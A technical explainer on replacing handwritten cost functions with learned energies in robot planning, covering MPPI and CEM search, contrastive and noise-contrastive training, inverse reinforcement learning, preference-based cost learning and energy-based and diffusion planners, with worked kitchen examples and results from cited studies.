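# Learned energies in place of handwritten cost functions in planning: effects on specification and robustness

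## Costs, energies and planners

In robotics and artificial intelligence, planning means working out a course of action before taking it. A planner predicts the future that each of many candidate courses would lead to, uses a cost function to give each future a number, and searches for the future with the best number. By convention, lower cost is better. Reward is minus cost, so minimising cost maximises reward.

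Engineers have usually written cost functions by hand. The alternative is to fit a model to data, such as recordings of people doing the task, and use the model's output as the cost. Researchers often call that output an energy, a term from physics, where systems tend to settle into low-energy states. The choice matters because the cost function is the planner's specification, which defines what counts as success. If the cost function omits something the designers care about, the search will sacrifice it whenever doing so lowers the cost even slightly.

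### States, models and replanning

A state describes a system at one moment in enough detail that the state and the next action together predict the next state. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, drove a one-fifth-scale car around a dirt track and described the car's state with seven numbers: two for position, then heading, roll, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. The actions were steering and throttle. A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states, with or without the actions between them.

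To score a future the planner must first predict it, and that is the job of a world model. For the car, Williams and colleagues fitted a small neural network to thirty minutes of human driving. Newer world models often start from camera images. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for comparing such models, describe two parts: an encoder that compresses an observation into a short list of numbers, and a predictor that takes those numbers and an action and returns the numbers for the next moment. With f for the world model, the planning problem is then

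minimise Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) over the actions, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

and c is the stage cost, the price of being in state sₜ and taking action aₜ.

Predictions drift away from reality, so most planners don't carry out the whole plan. In model predictive control, as described in the tutorial *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025), the controller observes the current state, optimises a sequence of actions over a fixed horizon, applies only the first action, then moves the horizon forward and repeats. The car replanned forty times a second with a two-second horizon, so it executed about one planned action in eighty. In their own experiments, however, Maes and colleagues ran the full optimised sequence, 25 steps of the simulated environment, before planning again.

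### A cost written by hand

For robot arms, a typical handwritten cost has three parts. Urain, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Implicit Priors for Motion Optimization*, write it as

c(τ) = c_obstacle(τ) + c_goal(τ) + c_smooth(τ)

A handwritten cost function might add three terms, which penalise collisions, distance from the goal and jerky motion. In practice each term also has a weight. Suppose a robot must carry a full cup of coffee across a kitchen. None of these terms depends on the cup's angle, so a plan that tips the cup slowly and smoothly on the way to the right spot scores very well. A designer can add a tilt term, but has to think of it first.

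The driving cost that Williams and colleagues used on a real car also had three weighted terms. The speed term squared the difference between actual and desired speed. The stabilising term squared the angle at which the car was sliding sideways and added 10,000 if that angle exceeded 0.75 radians, about 43 degrees. The track term rose from the middle of the track to its edges and added 10,000 × 0.9ᵗ for any predicted step t beyond the boundary.

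That factor of 0.9ᵗ helps the optimiser search and does not describe how the car should drive. A flat penalty worked in simulation with perfect dynamics but failed on the real vehicle, because a hard bump could throw nearly all the sampled trajectories off the track at once. Almost every candidate then took the full penalty, which left the optimiser no basis for choosing among them. With the decay, leaving the track at the very end of the horizon adds only about 2 to the cost before weighting, so those candidates remain viable. Handwritten costs often mix terms that describe the task with terms that help the search. Urain and colleagues give another example. Gradient-based optimisers need differentiable costs, so designers build smooth distance maps of the obstacles, which they must compute beforehand for each environment.

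The designer must also choose the weights, which set how much extra jerkiness a centimetre of clearance is worth. *PRISM* (2026), a study of planning for two-armed robots, reports that planners of this kind are highly sensitive to the relative weights, and that tuning them by hand is laborious, hard to reproduce and often specific to one version of a task. *A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion* (2025) tests this sensitivity directly, on a small scale, with a simulated robot that had to hold a target velocity on flat ground. The robot did ten runs of ten seconds at each weight setting, and the ordinary controller's performance changed significantly with the weights. *PRISM* automates the tuning with Bayesian optimisation, a method for searching settings that take a lot of time or computation to test, and this raised success rates on all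 four of its tasks. But somebody still has to write down the measure of success that the tuner uses.

### Energy, probability and cost

An energy-based model turns a number into a probability. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial that treats much of the field in these terms, give the definition

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Here x can be anything, including a state or a whole trajectory, and E(x) is its energy. The quantity Z is the partition function. It adds up exp(−E) over every possible x so that the probabilities sum to one. For trajectories of any length this sum is usually out of reach. Fortunately, comparisons don't need it, since

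p(x₁) / p(x₂) = exp(E(x₂) − E(x₁))

and Z has cancelled. Only differences in energy count, and adding 100 to every energy changes nothing.

Any planning cost c can define a probability distribution p(x) = exp(−c(x))/Z. Taking logarithms gives log p(x) = −c(x) − log Z. Because Z is the same for every x, the x with the lowest cost has the highest probability. If each cost term cᵢ defines a factor exp(−cᵢ), multiplying the factors adds the costs. Urain and colleagues recover their three-part motion cost this way. A handwritten cost is therefore already an energy, and a learned energy can be used wherever a handwritten cost was. In the platform of Maes and colleagues, for example, every planner calls a single model function to get the costs of a batch of candidate action sequences, and ranks the sequences using only those costs.

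The equivalence is about where the minimum lies. When an engineer writes a cost c, the matching probability, proportional to exp(−c), isn't meant to predict how often trajectories will occur. By contrast, when a model learns an energy by fitting a distribution to recorded trajectories, the probability is an estimate of how common such trajectories are in the recordings (see "How an energy is learned from data"). Dai and Du add that minimising an energy can make sense even where Z is infinite and no probability exists, as long as the energy has a minimum.

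### Temperature, and three routes across a kitchen

Planners usually divide the energy by a positive number λ, called the temperature, before taking the exponential, so that p(x) is proportional to exp(−E(x)/λ). Suppose the robot with the cup can go round the table (energy 1), between two chairs (energy 3) or past an open laptop (energy 5). At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 0.368, 0.050 and 0.007. They add up to Z = 0.424, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

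Setting the temperature to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling every energy. The exponentials become 0.135, 0.0025 and 0.00005, and the route round the table has a probability of 98 per cent.

| Route | Energy | λ = 2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the table | 1 | 0.665 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Between the chairs | 3 | 0.245 | 0.117 | 0.018 |
| Past the laptop | 5 | 0.090 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

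The order of the routes never changes. What changes is how firmly the planner commits to the front-runner: the odds of the first route against the second go from about 7 to 1 at temperature 1 to about 55 to 1 at temperature 0.5. That is welcome if the energies are right. If the model has underrated the danger of the first route, a lower temperature commits the robot more firmly to the mistake, a problem that "What harder search does to a learned score" takes up. (Williams and colleagues call the same λ the "inverse temperature", but it behaves as a temperature: lower values concentrate the probability.)

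### What is plausible and what is wanted

So far one number has covered everything about a trajectory. Dai and Du take it apart. Their planning distribution is

q(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/λ)

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory and p₀ is a prior, a distribution over trajectories that ignores the reward. The prior is itself a product over time steps of two factors: π₀(aₜ | sₜ), the chance of each action by default, and P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the chance of each next state.

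The formula gives the distribution q over trajectories that maximises the expected reward minus λ times KL(q‖p₀). The KL divergence measures how far q has moved from the prior p₀, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The objective can be rewritten as λ log Z minus λ times the KL divergence between q and p₀ exp(R/λ)/Z. The first term is constant, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which means q = p₀ exp(R/λ)/Z.

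Suppose the kitchen costs of 1, 3 and 5 cover only the task, and the prior comes from past recordings in which people took the three routes 10, 80 and 10 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, the planning distribution gives the first route a probability of 0.48 and the second 0.52, so the prior slightly outweighs the difference in cost. At temperature 0.5, the first route is again the most likely, at 0.87. According to Honda, only the cost matters as the temperature λ goes to zero, and only the prior matters as λ grows without limit.

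Taking the negative logarithm of q gives an energy with four terms, up to a constant:

E(τ) = − Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − Σ log π₀(aₜ | sₜ) − (1/λ) Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − (1/λ) r_T(s_T)

The first term, the dynamics, is high for trajectories that break physics, such as one in which a cup jumps a metre sideways. The second, the behaviour prior, is high for actions that are unusual in the data. The third covers rewards and costs along the way, such as spills and near misses. The fourth, the goal, scores the final state, such as whether the cup is on the right table. The temperature divides only the third and fourth terms.

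The first two of these terms describe what is plausible, meaning how the world moves and what people in the recordings tended to do. The last two specify what the designers want. A model fitted to ordinary recordings learns what the designers want only to the extent that the people recorded were doing it. If those people often spilled coffee, the model gives spilling a low energy. Because the four terms are added into a single number, a low total does not show whether the trajectory is common or good.

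Dai and Du point out another problem, which arises when the dynamics are random. Because q can be any distribution over trajectories, it also reweights the transitions towards favourable outcomes, as though the robot could control chance. The problem disappears when the dynamics are deterministic, and most planners work in that setting. They optimise a sequence of actions under a model, execute the first and plan again.

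### One step of MPPI and one step of CEM

The crudest way to search with a world model, as Honda describes it, is to sample many action sequences at random, predict where each leads, and keep the one with the lowest cost. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions. This method has two standard refinements.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) starts from the current plan, usually what remains of the previous one. It adds random noise to the plan to make K candidate sequences, the proposals V₁ to V_K, and runs each through the world model to get a total cost Sₖ. Each proposal then receives a weight, which *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes as

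wₖ = exp(−(Sₖ − ρ)/λ) / η

where ρ is the lowest cost in the batch and η makes the weights sum to one. The new plan is the weighted average of the proposals. The controller executes its first action, shifts the rest forward by one step and starts again. Subtracting ρ changes no weight, but it keeps the arithmetic alive. Williams and colleagues used λ = 12.5, and a cost of 10,000 would otherwise enter as exp(−800), which a computer rounds to zero. The method is greedy for computation: 1,200 proposals of 2.5 seconds each, forty times a second, means about 4.8 million calls to the world model every second.

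These weights are the exponentials from the kitchen example, with sampled plans in place of routes. If the random noise defines the prior p₀, the weighted average estimates the mean of the planning distribution q, not the lowest-cost plan. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) notes that the temperature must shrink to zero over the iterations to recover the true optimum of a deterministic problem, but Honda points out that a sharper target takes more samples to hit.

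The cross-entropy method (CEM) selects the lowest-cost action sequences instead of using the exponential. In *LeWorldModel* (2026), it draws 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, scores them with the world model, and uses the statistics of the best 30 (the "elites") to set the Gaussian for the next round. After 30 rounds, or 9,000 scored sequences, the plan is the mean of the last Gaussian. The version in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) refits both the mean and the covariance, so the search narrows as the elites become more similar.

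Suppose the three kitchen routes are proposals that begin with a turn of 10 degrees left, no turn, and a turn of 20 degrees right. MPPI averages them to 8.4 degrees left at temperature 1 and 9.8 degrees left at temperature 0.5. CEM with two elites weights both equally, so it gives 5 degrees left and would still do so if the second route cost 4.9 instead of 3. Either method's average may point the robot at a chair that stands between two good routes. Honda warns of this problem, using the example of a vehicle that steers into an obstacle it could have passed on either side.

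Williams and colleagues tested MPPI and CEM on the same track with the same cost function, though their CEM kept its covariance fixed and took the best fifth of the samples as elites. With the neural-network model, driving counter-clockwise at a target of 11 metres per second, their version of MPPI completed every lap. CEM completed only 66 per cent of its laps, though those were faster, at 8.4 seconds against 9.3. They attributed CEM's failures to weighting all elites equally, including trajectories that left the track. Driving clockwise, where the model predicted too much turn in the corners, MPPI completed only 76 per cent of its laps.

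## How an energy is learned from data

The meaning of low energy depends on the data the energy was learned from. Recordings show what tends to happen, demonstrations show what somebody chose to do, and comparisons show which of two outcomes a person prefers. Much of the training mathematics is the same in all three cases.

### Recordings, and the contrastive gradient

Suppose the data are plain recordings of states x, and a neural network computes the energy E(x). Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, looks for the network parameters that make the recordings most probable. Since p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, the average negative log-probability of the recordings is

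L = ⟨E(x)⟩_data + log Z

where angle brackets stand for an average. Lowering the energy of the recordings reduces the first term. A network could do that by lowering the energy of everything, but then log Z would rise by the same amount and cancel the gain. The gradient of log Z with respect to the parameters is

∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ −∇E(x) exp(−E(x)) dx = −⟨∇E(x)⟩_model

because exp(−E(x))/Z is the model's own probability for x. The whole gradient is therefore

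∇L = ⟨∇E(x)⟩_data − ⟨∇E(x)⟩_model

Each training step moves against this gradient, lowering the energy of recorded states and raising the energy of states drawn from the model (negative samples). The method is contrastive because each update depends only on the difference between the two sets.

Take the three kitchen routes again, with the same recordings of people as before. Let each route have its own adjustable energy, starting from its earlier cost. The gradient for a route is then its share of the recordings minus its probability under the model. One step of size 1 gives:

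| Route | Energy | Model probability | Share of recordings | New energy | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the table | 1 | 0.867 | 0.10 | 1.77 | 0.617 |
| Between the chairs | 3 | 0.117 | 0.80 | 2.32 | 0.356 |
| Past the laptop | 5 | 0.016 | 0.10 | 4.92 | 0.026 |

The updates shrink to zero as the probabilities approach each route's share of the recordings. The route between the chairs then has the lowest energy, and the other two are log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 higher. These differences no longer depend on the original costs, and a low energy now means that a route resembles the recordings.

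Transitions work the same way. The energy E(s, a, s′) is low when s′ is a plausible result of taking action a in state s. Many world models already contain such an energy. If a model predicts the next state with Gaussian error, its energy is the squared prediction error divided by twice the variance.

The model's probabilities are easy to compute for three routes but not for camera images or long trajectories. In those cases, the negative samples must come from a simulation such as Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a state slightly toward lower energy and adds a little random noise. Running the simulation to convergence at every training step is very slow, so a common shortcut, contrastive divergence, starts it at the recorded states and stops after a few steps. Dai and Du point out that the negatives then stay near the data, so training rarely samples or corrects low-energy regions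 far away. A planner may well reach those regions, since it searches for low energy much more widely than a few Langevin steps do.

### Telling recordings from noise

Noise contrastive estimation avoids sampling from the model altogether. It mixes the recordings with artificial samples from a known distribution pₙ, the noise, and trains a classifier to separate them. If there are ν noise samples for every recorded one, the classifier's probability that x is a recording is

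P(recorded | x) = exp(−E(x) − b) / (exp(−E(x) − b) + ν pₙ(x))

Training also fits an extra parameter, b. If the model is flexible enough to match the data distribution, then with enough data the best classifier has exp(−E(x) − b) equal to that distribution, so b equals log Z, the log of the partition function.

A variant called ranking NCE hides one recorded sample x₀ among K noise samples and trains the model to pick it out, with the loss

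−log [ (exp(−E(x₀))/pₙ(x₀)) / Σₖ (exp(−E(xₖ))/pₙ(xₖ)) ]

where the sum runs over all K + 1 samples. Here Z cancels, so there is no constant to fit. That suits energies that depend on a situation, such as E(s, a, s′), where every pair of state and action has a different Z.

The noise has to be hard to tell from the data. If the recordings show a robot in a kitchen and the noise puts it inside the walls, the classifier soon labels every example correctly, and the energy captures little beyond where the walls are. Dai and Du describe a world model that addresses this by adding Gaussian blur, at several strengths, to both the real and the false next states, so that the classifier can't rely on crude differences.

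### What the negatives decide

Ranking NCE divides by pₙ. Leave that division out, as many implementations do, and the best-fitting energy changes from −log p_data(x) to

E(x) = −log (p_data(x) / pₙ(x)) + constant

The energy now measures how much more common x is in the recordings than among the negatives. For the kitchen, with the same recordings throughout and the route between the chairs set to zero:

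| Source of the negatives | Shares of the negatives | Round the table | Between the chairs | Past the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes picked evenly | 33, 33, 33% | 2.08 | 0 | 2.08 |
| The robot's early test runs | 5, 80, 15% | −0.69 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Other people in the same kitchen | 10, 80, 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the negatives are spread evenly, the planner chooses the route people usually take. When they are the robot's test runs, it goes round the table, a route that only a tenth of the people took, because the robot took it even less often. When they match the recordings, the energy is flat and the planner has nothing to minimise. Training worked correctly in all three cases, but the choice of negatives determined what the energy measured.

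### Learning the slope instead

Score matching needs neither a partition function nor a set of negatives. The score is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to x, which is just −∇ₓE(x), because Z does not depend on x. The denoising version takes a recorded state x, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to get x̃, and trains the energy's slope at x̃ to match

∇E(x̃) ≈ (x̃ − x)/σ²

If a recording puts the robot at 2.00 metres and noise with σ = 0.1 metres moves it to 2.10, the target slope of the energy is 10 per metre, rising away from the recorded position. Averaged over many recordings and noise draws, these targets give the slope for the data distribution blurred by the noise. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, use the same principle in training, at a range of noise levels. Urain and colleagues add a denoising loss of this kind to smooth an energy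 for motion planning.

The weakness is that slopes are local. Dai and Du note that the learned score is inaccurate where data are scarce, such as in the gap between two clusters. Comparing the energy of going round the table with that of going between the chairs requires adding up the slopes along a path from one to the other, and that path crosses such a gap. An energy trained this way can therefore be accurate within each valley but wrong about the valleys' relative depths.

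### Demonstrations, with the physics set aside

A demonstration is a recording of somebody doing the task on purpose. Inverse reinforcement learning, which control engineers call inverse optimal control, tries to recover the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing. The problem has too many solutions: if the reward is the same everywhere, all behaviour is optimal, including whatever the demonstrator did. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning narrows the field by assuming that good trajectories are likely and worse ones exponentially less so. Dai and Du write its likelihood as

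p(τ) = (1/Z) ρ(s₀) ∏ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) exp(Σ r(sₜ, aₜ))

where ρ is the distribution of starting states and r is the reward to be learned. This is the planning distribution of the previous section at temperature 1, with no preference among actions by default. A planner knows r and looks for τ, while inverse reinforcement learning observes τ and fits r.

The dynamics P serve as the base measure, the distribution that the reward then reweights. P already rules out impossible motions, so the reward doesn't have to. And since P contains none of the reward's parameters, it drops out of the gradient of the log-likelihood:

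⟨Σ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)⟩_demonstrations − ⟨Σ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)⟩_model

Suppose one parameter is the reward per spill. If the demonstrators average 0.1 spills per trip and the model's trajectories average 0.4, the gradient is −0.3, and training lowers the reward per spill until the two averages agree.

Finding the 0.4, though, requires knowing how a near-optimal planner would behave under the current reward. This is a planning problem whose answer changes with the reward, so in principle every gradient step requires solving a new one. Dynamic programming can do this exactly in a small world with discrete states and known dynamics, but an exact solution is infeasible for a robot arm.

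Random dynamics add a subtler difficulty, because the planning distribution's optimism about chance carries over to the fitted reward. The likelihood above values an uncertain outcome by log⟨exp V⟩, where V is the value of the resulting state, instead of by the plain average ⟨V⟩. Suppose a shortcut ends well half the time, with value 0, and in a spill half the time, with value −10. The average is −5, but log⟨exp V⟩ is about −0.69. Even an infinite penalty for spilling could not push it below log 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If the demonstrators avoid the shortcut more than that value can explain, the fitted reward has to wrongly penalise the shortcut itself. A later version, maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, restores the plain average.

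### Making the planning affordable

One response is to choose a setting in which planning takes little computation. In *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) learn driving costs where the car's dynamics are known and deterministic. The energy then depends only on the control sequence, and Langevin dynamics can sample control sequences by passing gradients back through the predicted trajectory.

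They also try replacing the sampler with an ordinary trajectory optimiser, which they justify as sampling at temperature zero. The only negative is then the lowest-cost drive under the current cost. If the cost is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from the lane, training converges when the average of each feature is the same for the optimised drives as for the human ones. The method isn't designed to reproduce how much the human drives vary. This is reasonable if the aim is one good drive, but the resulting energy no longer reliably indicates how probable other drives are.

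Guided cost learning takes on the harder case of unknown dynamics. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimate Z from trajectories that the robot actually runs. If its current policy q produces M trajectories τⱼ, the loss for a cost c, fitted to N demonstrations τᵢ, is

(1/N) Σ c(τᵢ) + log (1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ))/q(τⱼ)

Dividing by q gives less weight to trajectories that the policy produces often, so the samples can come from a policy that is not optimal for the current cost. The estimate is best when q is close to the distribution that the cost defines. The robot therefore runs a few trajectories, updates the cost using all the samples collected so far, improves the policy a little, and repeats. No step has to solve the planning problem completely.

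Finn and colleagues first wrote a cost function by hand for a robot placing a plate in a dish rack. The robot moved fast and aggressively and cracked a plate during learning. With 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, guided cost learning succeeded every time on the dish task and 84.7 per cent of the time at pouring almonds into a cup. An earlier method that did not adapt its sampling policy never succeeded on the dish task and succeeded 10 per cent of the time at pouring.

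The learned costs were less reliable without the policies they were trained with. When the team kept the cost fixed and trained a new policy for new positions, the dish task still succeeded every time, but success at pouring fell to 34 per cent. The 84.7 per cent came from relearning the cost while training on the new cup position. The authors concluded that for complex skills the learned costs tended to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one could keep the policy and discard the cost. That option does not help a planner, which needs the cost.

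These learned costs also relied on human judgement. To choose among the many costs that fit the demonstrations, the loss included two handwritten assumptions about the task. One penalized abrupt changes in cost over time, and the other penalized demonstrations whose cost rose as they progressed.

### A reward or a policy

Implicit behavioural cloning learns an energy over actions directly, without a reward. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) train E(o, a), where o is the robot's observation and a is an action, to give the demonstrator's action a lower energy than randomly drawn counter-examples. The loss is ranking NCE with uniform noise, so pₙ is constant and omitting the division by it does not change the loss. The robot then acts by searching for the action with the lowest energy. The method uses no dynamics model and does no planning during training.

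The usual alternative, a network that outputs an action, tends to average the demonstrators' choices, so like MPPI it can steer into an obstacle between two good routes. An energy can assign low values to both routes and a high value to the obstacle between them. When a simulated robot arm pushed a block to a target using camera images, the energy succeeded in every test, while a network trained on squared error succeeded in 87 per cent. The energy did better on one kitchen task from a standard benchmark, scoring 3.37 against 1.76, but worse on another, scoring 1.51 against 2.15.

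Low energy here means "the demonstrator would do this now", which is a different quantity from a reward. If the demonstrator was optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, Dai and Du show that the policy's energy is

E(s, a) = −(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ

where Q is the value of taking action a and behaving well afterwards, and V is the value of the state. The whole future is already inside E, computed with the dynamics of the demonstrations. Give the robot a heavier arm, and the energy still recommends the pushes that suited the light one. A reward such as "minus ten per spill" still applies, and a planner can work out new pushes from it. So the learned reward is what transfers to new dynamics, at the price of all that planning during training. The pouring result is a reminder that it transfers only as far as the reward is accurate: there the cup had moved and the arm was the same.

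Some methods that resemble reward learning don't leave a usable reward after training. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's, while the robot learns to behave in ways the classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. When the robot succeeds, the best classifier outputs one half for everything (the bottom row of the table of negatives), so a planner can't use it to compare plans. Guided cost learning has a similar adversarial form, but it explicitly accounts for the policy's density q, so the learned cost remains usable after the policy matches the demonstrator.

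### Comparisons between trajectories

For some tasks nobody can write the cost or demonstrate the behaviour, but people can tell which of two attempts is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such judgements into a likelihood. With c for the cost of a trajectory,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(c(A) − c(B)))

If c(A) is 1 and c(B) is 3, the model gives A an 88 per cent chance of being chosen. If a person picks B, the loss is −log 0.12, or 2.13, and the gradient step raises c(A) and lowers c(B), each with weight 0.88. If the person had picked A, the weight would have been only 0.12. This is ranking NCE with two candidates, except that a person decides which one is the negative, so low energy now means that a candidate is preferred to the alternatives on offer.

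*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that minimising this loss recovers the true preference probabilities whenever some Bradley-Terry model can represent them. The result assumes the best possible fit to the whole distribution of comparisons. It does not establish how many comparisons are enough, or how well a controller will behave when it optimises a fitted cost.

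In *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025) test learning a cost from preferences on a small simulated system of three objects joined by springs. A model predictive controller must bring the objects to rest by pushing the outer two. The learned cost is a weighted sum of squares and products of positions, velocities and forces, and the controller minimises it directly. In one experiment, the judge preferred whichever trajectory had the lower value of a hidden cost of the same form. In another, the judge preferred whichever settled sooner, and broke ties by the smaller peak force. Accuracy is the share of 500 test pairs on which the learned cost agreed with the judge.

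| Comparisons | Hidden cost: accuracy | Hidden cost: average result (1 = using the hidden cost itself) | Settling time: accuracy | Settling time: median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 82.6% | 1.83 | 83.2% | 10 |
| 20 | 92.0% | 1.36 | 90.6% | 16 |
| 100 | 95.0% | 1.23 | 93.6% | 9 |
| 400 | 99.4% | 1.04 | 94.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 1.01 | 94.2% | 8 |

With a thousand comparisons, the controller did almost as well as it did with the hidden cost, and a few hundred came close. But accuracy on pairs poorly predicts how well the controller will do. Even random weights ranked more than four in five pairs the same way as the judge. In the settling-time experiment, 20 comparisons raised the accuracy from 83 to 91 per cent but made the controller worse, increasing the median from 10 steps to 16. The pairs test the cost only on existing trajectories, whereas the controller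 searches for new ones.

The tie-break mattered more than its minor role suggests. Without it, and with no limit on force, the controller trained on 1,000 comparisons settled in a median of 5 steps instead of 8, but its average peak force rose from 2.38 to 6.38. This happened because the comparisons no longer took force into account, so the controller didn't learn to limit it.

When a cost is learned from comparisons, a perfectly consistent judge and a model that can fit every answer leave its scale limited only by the penalty on large parameters, because multiplying all the costs by ten raises the likelihood. The learned cost may therefore rank two plans reliably even though the size of the gap between their costs depends on the strength of that penalty. MPPI weights plans by these gaps, so its temperature would need retuning.

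### Fewer questions, better chosen

*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose which comparisons to request, since each one takes a person's time. The algorithm starts with 20 labelled pairs on the same spring system and picks 20 more from a pool of 280. It looks for pairs where the current cost predicts a preference near one half. That rule alone can select pairs of nearly identical trajectories, because any cost gives a prediction near one half for them, so the algorithm also favours pairs whose two trajectories differ from each other and from the pairs already labelled.

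The controller trained on those 40 labels settled in an average of 8.48 steps over 200 starting states, compared with 8.86 for a controller trained on all 300. The judge preferred the 40-label controller in 101 of the 200 cases, effectively a tie.

Both trajectories in a pair must begin in the same state. Otherwise a trajectory that starts at rest in the right place ranks above all others, and the comparison provides no information about control. The 2025 experiments used pairs drawn at random from 50 trajectories with different starting points. Many of those pairs were probably easy, which may partly explain why random weights scored so well.

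A second strategy generates its own comparisons by running the current learned controller and another controller from the same new starting state. A judge then picks the one that did better. One side of every comparison is thus a sample of what the learned cost currently recommends, much like the negatives in maximum likelihood, so the judge can see a flaw that the controller has begun to exploit. In the test, the resulting controller did about as well as the 300-label controller, averaging 9.55 steps and being preferred in 98 of 200 cases. El Hasnaouy and colleagues warn that the strategy has no mechanism for exploring and can get stuck.

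The figure of forty comparisons understates how many a real user would have to make. In each round, the algorithm fitted two candidate costs and kept the one whose controller had the shorter worst-case settling time in ten test runs. A real user would need further comparisons to make that choice. Despite their titles, neither study involved human participants. A programmed rule judged the comparisons consistently, and a person who hesitates or changes their mind would probably have to answer more questions.

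## Planning by searching for low energy, and adding energies together

A planner can use an energy function fitted to recorded transitions. It sums the energy over the steps of a candidate trajectory, adds a term for the goal, and searches for the trajectory with the lowest total. Du, Lin and Mordatch (2019) built such a planner in *Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, and much of the later work has the same basic structure.

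### An energy over pairs of states

Their energy E(s, s′) takes two consecutive states and no action. It is low when the first state can lead to the second, whichever action the robot uses to get there. A plan is a list of states ending in s_T, and the planner minimises

E(τ) = Σ E(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) + ‖s_T − g‖²

where g is the goal. MPPI does the searching, but here it perturbs and averages the states themselves. An inverse dynamics model then works out which action takes the robot from each planned state to the next.

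Only the first term is learned. The squared distance to the goal is handwritten. Du and colleagues also tried replacing it with a learned energy, E(s_T, g), and both versions worked, but they used the handwritten one in their experiments because it made other constraints easier to add. Of the four parts of the energy described in the first section, they therefore learned the part for what is plausible and wrote the part for what is wanted by hand.

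They gave two reasons for leaving actions out. A planner that searches over actions can find odd sequences that take the world model outside its training data (see "Plans that exploit errors in the predicted future"), and a model of states alone can serve robots with different controls. In one test, they put a large obstacle that was absent from training in the path of a point moving on a plane. Scores here are summed negative distances to the goal, so closer to zero is better. The energy planner scored −61.94, and a planner using a feed-forward network to predict the next state from the current state and action scored −81.24.

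The energy can also be trained while the robot works. The robot makes a plan and follows it until the actual states clearly differ from the planned ones. Contrastive training then updates the energy, using the actual transitions as positive examples and the planned ones as negatives.

| Task and training data | Energy | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, random transitions collected beforehand | −72.07 | −65.06 |
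| Maze, online | −162.97 | −949.99 |
| Sawyer arm, random transitions collected beforehand | −9,569 | −10,326 |
| Sawyer arm, purposeful transitions collected beforehand | −4,438 | −5,041 |
| Sawyer arm, the same transitions in sequence | −5,114 | −12,838 |
| Sawyer arm, online, fixed goal | −3,782 | −9,360 |

The Sawyer is a robot arm with seven joints, simulated here. When trained on shuffled data collected in advance, the two models performed similarly, and the feed-forward network did better in the maze. The large gaps appear when consecutive training examples resemble each other. In the fifth row, the team fed both models the purposeful transitions in order, repeating each one 100 times, and the feed-forward network's performance collapsed even though the training was not online. Much of the online advantage therefore seems to come from how the two models learn from repetitive data,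 and less from planning with an energy.

The energy planner also used the simulator's true inverse dynamics. A version that estimated them from data scored −4,694, still well ahead. PPO, a standard method that learns a policy without a world model, scored −9,300 with the same amount of experience, but about −1,000 with 50 to 100 times as much.

The online version also explores unfamiliar places, a side effect the authors liked. It is never trained on transitions far from where the robot has been, so the energies there drift as the network changes, and some drift low. The planner then steers the robot toward those places. With no goal set, the simulated arm covered its whole workspace in less than a hundredth of the transitions that random movement needed. This is useful for exploring, but when the robot has a task, it means that a low energy can indicate a place the robot has never been (see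 "How far to trust an energy on unfamiliar states").

### Diffusion planners

A sum over pairs of states can miss faults that only show up over a longer stretch. Each step of a plan may be plausible while the whole wanders back and forth. Diffusion planners instead learn an energy over the entire trajectory, using the denoising method from the previous section at many noise levels. To make a plan, the planner starts from pure noise and repeats

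τ ← τ − γ∇E(τ, k) + ξ

where k is the current noise level, γ is a step size and ξ is a little fresh noise. The level k falls with each step. At high noise levels the landscape is smooth, with few valleys to get stuck in, and the detail comes in later.

What comes out is a sample from a prior over trajectories, p₀(τ), which covers the dynamics and the habits of whoever made the recordings. It contains no task. Diffuser, an early planner of this type, brings in the task by sampling from

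p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) h(τ)

where h is large for trajectories that meet the goal or earn a high return. Dai and Du describe two ways of doing this. For a goal, the planner fixes the first and last states at every denoising step and lets the model fill in the middle, much as an image model repairs a missing patch. For a return, a second network learns to predict how much reward a trajectory will collect, and the planner adds its gradient to every step. The strength of that push plays the part of 1/λ, so the temperature from the first section is back under another name.

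Decision Diffuser, a successor, works with states only and recovers the actions by inverse dynamics, as Du and colleagues did. It does without the second network. One model learns the energy both with a condition y, such as "high return", and without it, and the planner descends

(1 + w) E(τ | y) − w E(τ)

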